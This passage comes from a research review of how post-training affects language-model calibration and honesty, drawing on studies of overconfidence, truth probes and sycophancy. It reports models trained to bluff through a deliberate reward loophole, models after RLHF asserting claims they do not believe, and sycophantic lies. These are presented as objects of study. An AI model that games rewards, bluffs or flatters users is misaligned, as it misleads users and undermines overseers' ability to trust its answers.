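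They applied both methods to a version of Mistral-7B. DPO made the model less well calibrated on MMLU and TruthfulQA. The other method, with a large enough α, made it better calibrated than it had been at the start, at about the same accuracy as the DPO model. This is good evidence that the objective causes much of the overconfidence. But they did not measure hidden states, so we can't rule out that the entropy term also preserved some dimensions.

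*Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports a similar remedy for SFT. Label smoothing gives a little of the target probability to tokens other than the one in the training example, so training pushes the model less towards certainty. It reduced calibration error on MMLU and had a negligible effect on accuracy.

### A test for surviving uncertainty

Temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's scores by one constant, can show whether tuning has only inflated the model's confidence or has also removed information about which answers are likely to be wrong. When each question has two options, scaling never changes how answers rank by confidence across questions. With more options it can swap some of them, but it largely preserves how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If one constant restores calibration, and confidence separates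 right answers from wrong ones as well as it did in the base model, tuning has preserved the model's information about its uncertainty.

Good calibration after rescaling is not enough. When Xiao and colleagues trained a model only to reduce its ECE, the error fell almost to zero, but the model guessed at random and got 25 per cent of the questions right. The test therefore also has to measure discrimination, usually with the AUROC, which is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. An AUROC of 50 per cent is no better than guessing.

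| One constant corrects ECE | AUROC after alignment | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | As high as before | Training stretched the scale evenly |
| No | As high as before | Training stretched some answers more than others, but their order survived |
| Yes or no | Lower | The output probabilities lost information about uncertainty |

Even a lower AUROC would not prove that the hidden states had lost the information, since the output layer may no longer express it. A fair comparison must also account for changes in accuracy. If alignment teaches a model to answer the easy questions it used to get wrong, its remaining errors are all on hard questions, and that alone can change AUROC.

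### What rescaling recovers

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) describes a quick experiment with an RLHF model that looked very badly calibrated. Dividing its scores by the same constant, 2.5, largely fixed the problem on several independent tests. The paper warns that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways this can't repair.

Xiao and colleagues found a less complete recovery in their four models. They also tried their own remedy, fine-tuning the aligned model on 3,000 questions with their correct answers. The table gives ECE in per cent, first on new questions from the same datasets and then on ARC-Challenge, a science test they had not used for the fine-tuning.

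| Model | Aligned | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuning | Aligned, ARC | Temperature scaling, ARC | Fine-tuning, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tülu) | 19.5 | 11.3 | 2.4 | 12.1 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Vicuna-7B | 14.2 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 8.5 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 15.6 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 13.3 | 11.6 | 2.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 20.1 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 13.2 | 9.9 | 4.2 |

On the original datasets, adjusting a single temperature removed between 42 and 60 per cent of the error, so that share was probably due to the scale of the logits. The rest could reflect lost information, but uneven stretching of the logits would have the same effect. Wang and Zhang also found error that a single temperature could not correct in compressed image classifiers, so the presence of such error is not enough to identify its cause.

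Fine-tuning reduced ECE to between 2.39 and 6.51 per cent, but this doesn't prove that the aligned models had kept all their uncertainty, because the correct answers supplied new information. Accuracy on the original datasets also rose by one to four points. A second version of the fine-tuning, which also trained on the text of the questions, raised accuracy much further, to about 83 per cent or more in three models, but left an ECE of 5 to 10 per cent. Xiao and colleagues suggest that beyond some level of accuracy, a model can no longer be perfectly calibrated.

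The first version did not undo the preference training. On a set of reply pairs, all four models chose the preferred reply slightly more often than before. A model can therefore behave the way people want without being overconfident.

In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) address the uneven stretching by predicting a separate temperature for each token. Their method improved calibration by 10 to 50 per cent over earlier methods on three benchmarks, which suggests that RLHF distorts confidence more in some contexts than in others.

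Stretching may not be the only problem in some models. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* reports that the probabilities of answer options were "actively anti-calibrated" in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, though they were highly calibrated in most other models. If this means that higher confidence went with lower accuracy, temperature scaling can't fix it, because dividing the logits by a positive constant doesn't reverse their order.

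### Does confidence still separate right from wrong?

*Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets. Most models were clearly overconfident, and more accurate models were no better calibrated. But for the ten most accurate models, confidence predicted correctness better than chance in 99 of 100 tests. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, also rose with accuracy, with a correlation of 0.83.

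| Chat model | Accuracy (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1 | 51.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6 | 71.2 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2 | 59.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3 | 75.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6 | 85.5 |

Plaut and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning distorts information about uncertainty without erasing it. Their results rule out a complete loss in the better models, but they can't rule out a partial loss because the researchers tested no base models. GPT-3.5 Turbo and SOLAR 10.7B were equally accurate, but GPT-3.5's confidence was a much better guide to whether its answers were correct. SOLAR may have lost some of this information in post-training, or never had it.

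Mingyi Liu, an independent researcher, compared base and aligned models in *The Alignment Tax* (2026) and found that one measure of uncertainty can stop working after alignment while another still works. A common measure is how much a model's answers differ when it is asked the same question several times. Liu sampled ten answers to each TruthfulQA question and grouped similar answers into clusters. For Qwen3-14B, all ten answers fell into one cluster on 1.0 per cent of questions before alignment and 28.5 per cent afterwards.

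When all the answers to a question fall into one cluster, this method gives that question an uncertainty of zero. This happened on 40 per cent of the questions in a larger test of aligned models. Because these questions all get the same score, the method's AUROC on them is exactly 50 per cent. The spread of the model's probabilities over possible next tokens had an AUROC of 60.3 per cent on these questions. That is a weak signal, but it shows that the probabilities can differ between questions even when the answers to each question all agree.

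In a model trained with SFT and then DPO, the spread of probabilities also fell at each stage, from 1.175 nats in the base model to 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO. The share of questions with single-cluster answers rose from 0 to 1.5 and then 4.0 per cent. DPO therefore caused most of the change in both measures. But the share was only 0.5 per cent in a Tülu 3 model, which was trained with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), so the size of the effect depends on the training recipe.

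These results make complete erasure unlikely, but alignment may still remove some information. Testing this would require AUROC figures for the same model before and after alignment, on the same questions. Researchers report ECE far more often, and Mingyi Liu's main comparison of base and aligned models measures output collapse by counting clusters of answers.

### Overconfidence that depends on the prompt

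Some overconfidence disappears without any change to the model's weights. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed tuned models an MMLU question with a proposed answer and asked how confident they were that it was correct. The same answer appeared in either the assistant's message or the user's. On average, the models gave "true" a probability 15.8 points higher when the answer was in the assistant's message.

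Moving the answer to the user's message lowered ECE by 9.8 points on average with this way of asking, and by 26.1 points when the models chose from phrases such as "low" and "very high". If a fixed loss of dimensions caused the overconfidence, changing the speaker's label would not reduce it. However, the researchers report no AUROC, so the move may have lowered confidence in right and wrong answers alike.

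Base models can show a similar effect. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested how well a model's confidence in the meaning of its answer, regardless of wording, matched its accuracy. On mathematics problems, base models were well calibrated when they answered immediately but poorly calibrated when they wrote out their reasoning first. These models had no post-training, so their poor calibration could not have come from post-training changing their representations.

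### The squeezing effect

DPO's treatment of rejected replies can also sharpen a model's probabilities. Ren and Sutherland (2024) call this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*.

Language models turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. When training pushes down the probability of one option, gradient descent lowers that option's score and raises every other score in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of those other options gains the most.

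Suppose four options have probabilities of 60, 30, 9 and 1 per cent, and one training step pushes down the last option. With a step size of one, the scores of the first three rise by 0.60, 0.30 and 0.09, and the score of the last falls by 0.99.

| Option | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 68.3% |
| B | 30% | 25.3% |
| C | 9% | 6.2% |
| D (rejected) | 1% | 0.2% |

Option D could lose only one point, but A gained more than eight, mostly from B and C, which training had not targeted. The effect is worst when the rejected option was already unlikely, which is common in DPO because the replies in a fixed dataset usually come from people or other models.

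Ren and Sutherland tested the idea on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. During DPO, almost every reply they tracked became less likely, including the preferred replies. To find where the probability had gone, they recorded the log-probability of whichever token was most likely at each point in the preferred replies. The total rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data. By comparison, SFT had raised the log-probability of the preferred replies themselves from −130 to −90.

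Squeezing makes a model more confident in the output it already gave the highest probability, whether or not that output is correct. It needs only a softmax, and Ren and Sutherland prove it occurs even in simple logistic regression, which has no hidden layers to collapse. The experiment did not measure calibration, so we don't know how much squeezing contributes to overconfidence in chat models.

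The researchers reduced the effect by first running SFT on both the preferred and the rejected replies, so that the rejected ones were no longer improbable when DPO began. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT chose the resulting model's replies over the ordinary model's 69 per cent of the time, and Claude chose them 60 per cent of the time. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* traces squeezing to errors that grow quickly in directions where the loss curves steeply, and changes the optimiser to counteract this.

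### Looking for the dial inside the model

If post-training acts like a change of temperature, some part of the model might control that temperature. Du and colleagues examined one candidate, entropy neurons, which have large weights but barely favour any token over another. These neurons act through the normalisation step before the output layer, where they can scale down all the scores together. This makes the model less confident without changing its answer.

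Du and colleagues looked for entropy neurons in the last layer of Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral models. They took the quarter of neurons with the largest weights, then selected the ten with the most even effect across the vocabulary. The base and post-trained models had largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights. The researchers conclude that these neurons can't explain why the models differ in confidence.

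This null result is evidence against one simple mechanism, but it doesn't rule out a change of scale. The comparison covered only the neurons' weights, and the same neurons could still respond more or less strongly after training. The training objective also gives no special role to a general control over confidence. In the worked case with one-token replies, DPO moves the hidden state along the difference between two output vectors, which can raise the model's confidence in one reply without involving entropy neurons.

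### Confident words and guesses

A model's wording can be overconfident for a different reason. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) traces overconfidence after RLHF to reward models that give higher scores to confident replies regardless of their quality. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), one reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, compared with 0.82 for statements with added expressions of certainty and −1.86 for statements with expressions of doubt. Training on such scores strongly rewards a model for leaving out expressions of doubt.

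The tested models preferred expressions of certainty to expressions of doubt even at higher temperatures. Correcting a model's probabilities may therefore not change how confident it sounds. A model can also learn to hedge more without its probabilities becoming more accurate.

Scoring rules can also encourage a model to guess instead of answering "I don't know". *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give both "I don't know" and a wrong answer zero points. A model with only a 10 per cent chance of being right then raises its expected score by guessing. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50 per cent. The threshold rises to 67 per cent if a wrong answer loses two points.

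Plaut and colleagues tried both of these penalties. They used 20 questions with known answers to choose a confidence cut-off, then withheld any answer that fell below it. This improved scores substantially without retraining the models. The models' probabilities contained usable information about uncertainty that did not show in their replies.

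## Does a model still represent the truth when it says something false?

If fine-tuning makes a model dishonest by collapsing its representations, researchers should be unable to find the truth in its hidden states. But training might instead reward replies whether or not they are true. The model could then learn to give false replies while its hidden states still separate truth from falsehood. Truth probes can be used to tell these explanations apart.

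### How a truth probe works

Du and colleagues, whose causal tracing showed that tuned models keep common facts in nearly the same places, also built one of the simplest kinds of truth probe.

1. They collected simple statements that were clearly true or clearly false.
2. They ran each statement through the model after four worked examples and recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, in a layer that causal tracing had picked out.
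3. They subtracted the average hidden state of the false statements from that of the true ones. The result, t, is the truth direction.
4. To classify a new statement with hidden state h, they computed h·t. A high score means "true".

Suppose hidden states have two dimensions, and the average is (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. Then t is (2, 0). True statements score 6 on average and false ones score 2, so a sensible cutoff is 4. A new statement at (2.6, 4) scores 5.2, so the probe classifies it as true. The second coordinate, which might encode the topic, has no effect on the score.

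A probe's direction and cutoff can fail separately. If fine-tuning adds 2 to the first coordinate of every hidden state, the average scores rise to 10 for true statements and 6 for false ones, and a probe with the old cutoff will classify nearly every statement as true. The probe's AUROC does not change, because every score rises by the same amount and the two groups stay as far apart as before.

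An accurate probe does not prove that a model represents truth, or that it uses the direction the probe found. The labels come from the facts, or from a researcher's definition of a lie, and the probe learns whatever separates the two sets of examples. That could be truth, how common a statement is, or what the user expects to hear. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, extracted one direction that separated honest from dishonest text in many domains, and others that worked in only one domain. They then pushed the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model along each direction while it answered 1,024 factual questions. The domain-specific directions increased the model's log-probability advantage for right answers over wrong ones by 0.05 on average, while the general direction reduced it by 0.07. Both effects are small, but they suggest that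 a direction can separate honest from dishonest text well without helping the model answer correctly.

A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is gone, either, since it may have moved to another direction, layer or token.

### The truth direction after instruction tuning

Du and colleagues tested whether a truth direction from a base model still works after post-training. They trained probes on five sets of statements and tested them on a sixth, so a probe could not succeed by learning the topic of its test set. The table gives the probes' percentage accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B.

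| Test statements | Base probe on base model | Tuned model's probe on tuned model | Base probe on tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 81.06 | 94.65 | 95.91 |
| Spanish–English translations | 97.16 | 95.18 | 98.94 |
| Inventors | 92.72 | 88.73 | 92.18 |
| Classes of animal | 97.20 | 98.75 | 96.46 |
| Symbols of elements | 92.02 | 96.18 | 95.13 |
| General facts | 77.05 | 82.47 | 80.86 |

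On the tuned model, probes trained on the base model averaged 93.2 per cent, and probes trained on the tuned model itself averaged 92.7 per cent. If post-training had erased the truth direction or turned it far from its original position, the base model's probes should have done much worse. On statements about cities, truth was easier to read after tuning than before.

Adding the direction to the hidden state of a false statement also pushed the model's verdict towards "TRUE", and subtracting it from that of a true statement pushed the verdict towards "FALSE". On a scale where 1 is a complete reversal, the base model's direction scored 0.90 when applied to the tuned model for statements about cities, and the tuned model's own direction scored 0.88. The two scores differed by at most 0.04 on each of the six sets. By contrast, post-training does change the refusal direction, which separates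 the hidden states of requests a model refuses from those of requests it answers.

These results are evidence against models generally losing their representation of truth during post-training. However, the models were judging short statements written by others, and they were not rewarded for wrong answers. To test whether collapse explains dishonesty, researchers need a model that has learned to say false things.

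### Paying a model to bluff

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained models this way on purpose. Their main task uses logic puzzles, each with some facts, some rules and a goal. The right answer is DERIVABLE if the goal follows from the facts and UNDERIVABLE if it doesn't. The model can support DERIVABLE with a proof and UNDERIVABLE with a list of everything that does follow, and a program checks both kinds of evidence.

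The reward contains a deliberate loophole. A valid proof earns 1, and answering UNDERIVABLE with a valid list earns r, but answering DERIVABLE without a valid proof still earns b. When the goal doesn't follow, bluffing with DERIVABLE always earns b, whereas an honest attempt earns r only if the list is correct, which happens with probability p.

The training algorithm, GRPO, samples eight answers to each puzzle, then makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Suppose k of n answers to an underivable puzzle are bluffs. The expected average reward is [kb + (n−k)pr]/n, so a bluff beats the average by

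(n−k)(b − pr)/n.

Training therefore favours the bluff if b is greater than pr, and the honest attempt if b is less than pr. With b = 0.6, p = 0.77 and r = 0.62, an honest attempt earns 0.48 on average. If half of the answers are bluffs, the overall average is 0.54, so bluffs earn 0.06 more than the average and honest attempts earn 0.06 less.

Bottman and Oblomkov compared this reward with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, whether or not the list was correct. Both gave the same average reward at the start. The table shows the share of underivable puzzles on which a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model still gave the honest answer after 100 or 160 steps. That share started at 99 per cent.

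| r | Starting value of pr | pr/b | Honest answers with the checker (%) | Honest answers with the lottery (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 68–85 | 0–1 |
| 0.83 | 0.64 | 1.07 | 94–96 | 87 |
| 2.33 | 1.80 | 3.00 | 100 | 100 |

In the row for 0.95, bluffing earned slightly more reward at first, and honesty fell to between 6 and 48 per cent. But the checker rewarded only correct lists, so the model got better at writing them, and p rose from 0.77 to about 0.87. Honest attempts then earned more reward than bluffs, and honesty recovered. Under the lottery, writing better lists earned no extra reward, and all four runs collapsed.

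The full condition for a training step to increase honesty is

p̃r/b > 1 + κ,

where p̃ is the success rate on puzzles for which the model still gives both answers. The term κ comes from the derivable puzzles, where DERIVABLE is the right answer. Training on them makes the model more likely to say DERIVABLE everywhere, which adds to the pressure to bluff. In this model, 1 + κ was about 3.7 at the start and fell close to 1 within 13 to 18 steps, as the model settled on the right answer to the derivable puzzles. Runs with a ratio slightly above 1 therefore became less honest before they recovered.

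Rewarding the honest answer too heavily also causes errors. In a version of the task with Python programs, "correct" was the unchecked answer and "buggy" was the one that needed evidence. At a ratio of 3, two code models labelled only 45 and 52 per cent of correct programs as correct, down from 80 and 74 per cent before the training.

Across seven combinations of model and task, no run that started with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse. This is good evidence for the incentive explanation, because the same starting model became honest or dishonest depending on the reward. The collapse hypothesis gives no reason to expect the change near the point where bluffing starts to earn more reward than trying.

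### Reading the truth in a bluffing model

Before the reinforcement learning began, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a linear probe to tell derivable puzzles from underivable ones. The probe used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers, and was 99 per cent accurate. They then applied it unchanged to ten models that had started from the same base and almost stopped giving honest answers.

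The old probe still separated the two kinds of puzzle, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99. It classifies a puzzle as derivable if the score is above zero. With this original cutoff, its accuracy was only 50.8 to 72.5 per cent, because it classified most underivable puzzles as derivable, just as the models did. In the bluffing models, underivable puzzles averaged between +2 and +13, which is lower than the +22 to +27 for derivable ones but still above zero. In the models that ended up honest, underivable puzzles averaged between −9 and −18.

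Training had moved the underivable puzzles past the cutoff without merging them with the derivable ones. New probes that Bottman and Oblomkov trained on the bluffing models were 97.5 to 98.8 per cent accurate, so the models had kept almost all of the distinction between the two kinds of puzzle, and the false answers can't have been due to its absence.

This is the most direct test of the collapse explanation of dishonesty, and the results contradict that explanation. But the reinforcement learning lasted at most 160 steps, so we don't know whether a model that bluffed for much longer would gradually lose the distinction. On harder puzzles, where the original probe was only 90 per cent accurate, its AUROC in the collapsed models was between 0.895 and 0.953. The models were small, the probe results cover only the logic puzzles, and the reward came from a program instead of human preferences.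 Bottman and Oblomkov also didn't measure effective rank, so the models may have lost dimensions unrelated to whether a goal was derivable.

An old probe won't always work this well. According to Bottman and Oblomkov, Nabi (2026) found that GRPO can rotate the direction of a retrained probe without changing its accuracy. If true and false statements start 10 units apart along the old direction and the difference between them rotates by 60 degrees, the old probe measures a gap of only 5 units. At 90 degrees it measures no gap, while a retrained probe still measures all 10 units. If all the hidden states rotate together, the eigenvalues of their covariance stay the same, so effective rank would not change either.

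Other studies that Bottman and Oblomkov describe also found information in models that their output did not express. Shi et al. (2026) report that SFT made models worse at saying "I don't know", although probes could still tell answerable from unanswerable questions, including some probes taken unchanged from the base model. Taufeeque et al. (2026) had more mixed results after reinforcement learning on code. A probe retrained for that task could separate honest code from code that exploited the tests, but general deception probes did much worse.

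### Belief and assertion after RLHF

Preference training can create a similar incentive, because people may reward a reply because it pleases them. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit, speech produced with indifference to the truth. The paper studies Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction.

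In their main test, the model acts as a shopping assistant and a user wants a product with a certain feature. The model is privately told that the cheapest product has the feature, told that the product lacks the feature, or told nothing about the feature. The user sees only the prices. A second language model then classifies what the assistant said about the feature. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B.

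| What the assistant was told | Said the product had the feature, before RLHF (%) | Said so after RLHF (%) |
|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5 | 97.8 |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9 | 84.5 |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8 | 67.9 |

The model's claims therefore depended much less on the information it had. Cramér's V fell from 0.575 to 0.269, on a scale where 0 means two things are unrelated and 1 means one fully determines the other.

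To see whether the model had become confused, Liang and colleagues also asked it about the feature in a multiple-choice question. They took the probability it gave to "true" as its belief and compared that with what it told users. Their "Bullshit Index" is 1 minus the absolute correlation between belief and claim. Suppose a model's beliefs in four statements are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, the correlation is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it also asserts the third, the index rises to 0.35, even though its beliefs haven't changed. A model that always said the opposite of what it believed would also have a low index, because its claims would still depend on its beliefs. Only the sign of the correlation, which the index ignores, would show that it was lying.

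After RLHF, the models asserted claims much more often, especially claims in which their measured belief was low. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had become less committed to reporting the truth, but not much more confused about it. The change is therefore better explained by incentives than by a collapse of the models' representations. The reward could easily have encouraged such claims, since shoppers like to hear that the cheapest product has what they want.

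Their evidence is weaker than Bottman and Oblomkov's, because this "belief" is another output of the same trained model, not a reading of its hidden states. Preference training can distort such probabilities too, as the evidence on overconfidence showed. The experiment also does not test stored knowledge, because the prompt supplied the relevant fact. When the prompt did not mention the feature, the model had no truth to conceal, and its claims were guesses presented as facts. The clearest cases of dishonesty are therefore those where the prompt said that the feature was missing.

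### Sycophancy and the geometry of truth

Sycophancy is agreeing with a user's view, or flattering the user, at the expense of accuracy. It is the strongest evidence for the view that post-training damages a model's representation of truth, because probes that work well elsewhere often fail to detect sycophancy.

Ying and colleagues first asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct science and mathematics questions to find its default answers. They then repeated each question with an invented biography of the user, who claimed to be an expert and proposed an answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a sycophantic lie. They paired each lie with a case that had the same question and biography, but where the user proposed a different answer and the model kept its default one.

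Probes trained on one kind of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction or ethics) worked well on the others, but their AUROC on sycophantic lies was about 0.55, barely better than chance. The researchers then compared base and chat models, using probes trained on all of these kinds except ethics.

| Llama model | AUROC on sycophantic lies, base | AUROC on sycophantic lies, chat |
|---|---|---|
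| 70 billion parameters | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.74 | 0.59 |

The smaller Llama and the Qwen models showed similar changes. Post-training seems to move a model's representations of sycophantic falsehoods away from those of other falsehoods, so a detector trained on ordinary facts becomes worse at finding the sycophantic ones. This qualifies the result of Du and colleagues, because the truth direction can survive for statements that a model reads but still work poorly for detecting the false answers it gives to please a user.

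However, post-training reorganised the model's representations without erasing the difference between sycophantic and honest answers. A probe trained on sycophantic lies detected new ones in the 70-billion-parameter chat model with an AUROC above 0.95, and a single probe trained on every domain also did well on all of them. Neither probe could have worked if that difference had been lost.

Ying and colleagues also found that the usual way of comparing probes can exaggerate how much they differ. The ordinary cosine between two probe directions treats every dimension equally, even those in which the hidden states barely vary. They therefore weighted each dimension by the covariance Σ of the test data:

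similarity(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv).

The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, so their ordinary cosine is 0. But if the hidden states have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, their weighted similarity is 99/101, or 0.98, and probes along the two directions would rank nearly all examples in the same order. The weighted measure explained 98 per cent of the variation in how well a probe for one domain worked in another, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine. A low cosine between probes from before and after fine-tuning could therefore greatly exaggerate how far the truth direction has moved. Even by the weighted measure, though, probes for sycophancy were less similar to probes for other kinds of truth in the chat models than in the base models.

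Some of the answers Ying and colleagues count as lies may have been sincere. If a self-described expert suggests another answer, a model might switch because its hidden states now represent that answer as more likely. A probe for ordinary truth would then be right not to flag a lie. The near-perfect probe distinguishes changed answers from unchanged ones, but that doesn't show that the model still represented its first answer as true. To find out, researchers would have to compare how the hidden states represent the truth of each answer option before and after the user's suggestion.

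### Does SFT change this geometry more than DPO?

The chat models in that comparison had gone through several kinds of training, so the comparison can't show which kind changed the geometry. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to be more or less sycophantic, with either SFT or DPO, and compared each trained model with the base model.

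They first selected 92 internal units whose activity helped to predict sycophancy. Then they found the few directions that captured most of the variation in these units' activity, and measured how much the space spanned by those directions overlapped with the original space during training. An overlap of 1 means that the space did not move, and 0 means that the new directions are perpendicular to all the old ones. They also measured how well the original directions still separated sycophantic replies from others, compared with the trained model's own directions.

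| Training | Goal | Overlap with base | Average angle | Separation retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | More sycophancy | 0.773 | 24.7° | 0.966 |
| SFT | Less sycophancy | 0.804 | 22.0° | 0.814 |
| DPO | More sycophancy | 0.938 | 10.1° | 0.998 |
| DPO | Less sycophancy | 0.939 | 9.7° | 0.995 |

SFT moved the geometry of sycophancy more than twice as far as DPO did, and running DPO after SFT did not restore the original geometry. In the version trained for more sycophancy, the overlap with the base model was 0.721. Wang and colleagues conclude that SFT tends to change the geometry of a behaviour, while reward optimisation mostly changes how the model uses its existing geometry.

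This fits the earlier prediction that DPO mainly shifts the average hidden state. But DPO is the only reward-based method in the paper's controlled comparison, so the conclusion may not hold for RLHF with a separate reward model. DPO may also have preserved the geometry because it changed the behaviour less. On the first of the two behaviour scores, models trained in opposite directions scored 0.886 and 0.442 with SFT, but 0.370 and 0.342 with DPO. A fairer comparison would stop both methods once they had changed the behaviour by the same amount.

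Directions can rotate without any of them disappearing, so even the larger movement after SFT is not evidence of collapse. The original directions still had 81 to 97 per cent of the separating power of the new ones.

In the same study, Wang and colleagues also report a more direct measure of dimensionality: the number of components that account for 90 per cent of the variance in the units linked to sycophancy. Across ten public pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the number fell in seven pairs and rose in three. It dropped from 12 to 6 in Mistral-Nemo but grew from 8 to 20 in Llama-3.1-8B. This is weak evidence that tuning narrows the representations in these units, since chance alone would produce seven or more falls out of ten about 17 per cent of the time. The researchers also selected the units separately for each model and usually selected fewer in the tuned one, which could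 itself reduce the number of components.

The same figures provide a rough check of whether narrowing removes information. In four of the seven pairs where tuning reduced the number of components, the score for separating sycophantic replies from others rose. So concentrating these activations in fewer directions did not consistently make the two kinds of reply harder to tell apart.

### Training for warmth

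Sycophancy can also increase when developers change only a model's tone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used GPT-4o to make the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations warmer without changing their content. They then trained GPT-4o and four smaller models on these conversations with SFT, and tested all five on factual and medical questions.

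The warm models made more mistakes on every test. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points when a question came without personal remarks, 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer.

The experiment comes close to fine-tuning for behaviour alone, since the rewritten replies were supposed to differ only in tone. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that the training caused a harmful loss of information, and Ibrahim and colleagues ran several tests relevant to this question.

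The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations with replies in a cold style that was direct, brief and emotionally neutral. Depending on the model and condition, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original's to 13 points lower. This kind of fine-tuning therefore doesn't have to make a model less accurate, so the content of the warm replies must matter. But warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth, and GPT-4o could have softened some facts when it rewrote replies to be warm, despite its instructions. The researchers checked a random sample of 50 rewritten messages.

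The warm models also did about as well as the originals on school mathematics and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, except for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, whose MMLU score dropped by 8.6 points. That model, the smallest, may have lost knowledge. A large general loss is unlikely in the others, but MMLU has different questions from the tests on which the warm models got worse, so it can't show that they kept every fact they failed to give.

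Models can become less accurate without any new training, which is the strongest evidence that collapse isn't a necessary cause. Ibrahim and colleagues used a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation, to tell three of the original models to be warmer. Accuracy often fell, by up to 14 points in one model when users proposed wrong answers, although the effect was usually smaller and less consistent than after fine-tuning. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so it can't have erased any facts from the model. It changes which reply the model gives, perhaps because people in its training text often avoid contradicting someone they want to comfort.

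Fine-tuning usually caused more errors than the prompt did, so it could still be doing something the prompt does not. Nobody has yet reported probing these warm models. If a new probe could find the right answers in their hidden states to the questions they now get wrong, the additional errors would also be only in what the models say. If the probe failed on facts that a probe could still read in the cold models, training for warmth would have damaged the models' knowledge as well as their honesty.

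## Does preventing collapse protect knowledge and honesty?

If fine-tuning harms a model by removing dimensions, a method that keeps those dimensions during the same training should prevent the harm. Vision researchers made their case by changing the training and showing that the spectrum widened and accuracy rose. Most of the similar remedies tried on language models since 2020 reduced some measured harm, but each changed more than the number of dimensions, and hardly anyone tested calibration or honesty.

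### Making the model less sensitive to noise

*Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2020) uses "representational collapse" in its own sense, to mean that pretrained representations become less useful for other tasks when a model is fine-tuned on one. The paper measures this with probes, not by counting dimensions. It also does not measure how far the hidden states move, because adding a constant to every state moves them all without removing any information.

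Their remedy, R3F, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

λ [ KL(p(x) ‖ p(x+z)) + KL(p(x+z) ‖ p(x)) ].

Here x is the embedded input, z is a tiny amount of random noise and p gives the model's output probabilities. The loss rises whenever the noise changes the output, so training tends to make the output less sensitive to small changes in the input. A stricter version, R4F, also limits how much the final classifier can magnify differences between representations. Neither penalty compares the model with its pretrained version or rewards representations that use more dimensions.

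R3F raised a model's average accuracy on a language-inference test in 15 languages from 80.9 to 81.2 per cent, and R4F raised it to 81.4. On summaries of Reddit posts, R3F increased the word overlap with reference summaries from 24.2 to 30.3. To test for collapse, the researchers fine-tuned a model to classify sentiment, froze it and trained probes for six other tasks. One of the two methods gave the best probe on every task, and ordinary fine-tuning gave the worst. This suggests that fine-tuning can make representations less useful for other tasks and that gentler training limits the damage. It doesn't show that the damage came from lost dimensions.

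Later researchers had less success with R3F. Razdaibiedina, Khetan and colleagues (2022), in *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse*, tested it on BERT-large with 13 datasets. It beat ordinary fine-tuning on six, tied on two and did worse on five. They used the same learning rate for every method, though, which may have put R3F at a disadvantage.

Their own method, REPINA, penalises lost information more directly. If h₀(x) is the pretrained hidden state and h(x) the fine-tuned one, the penalty is

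min over φ of Σ ‖h₀(x) − φ(h(x))‖²,

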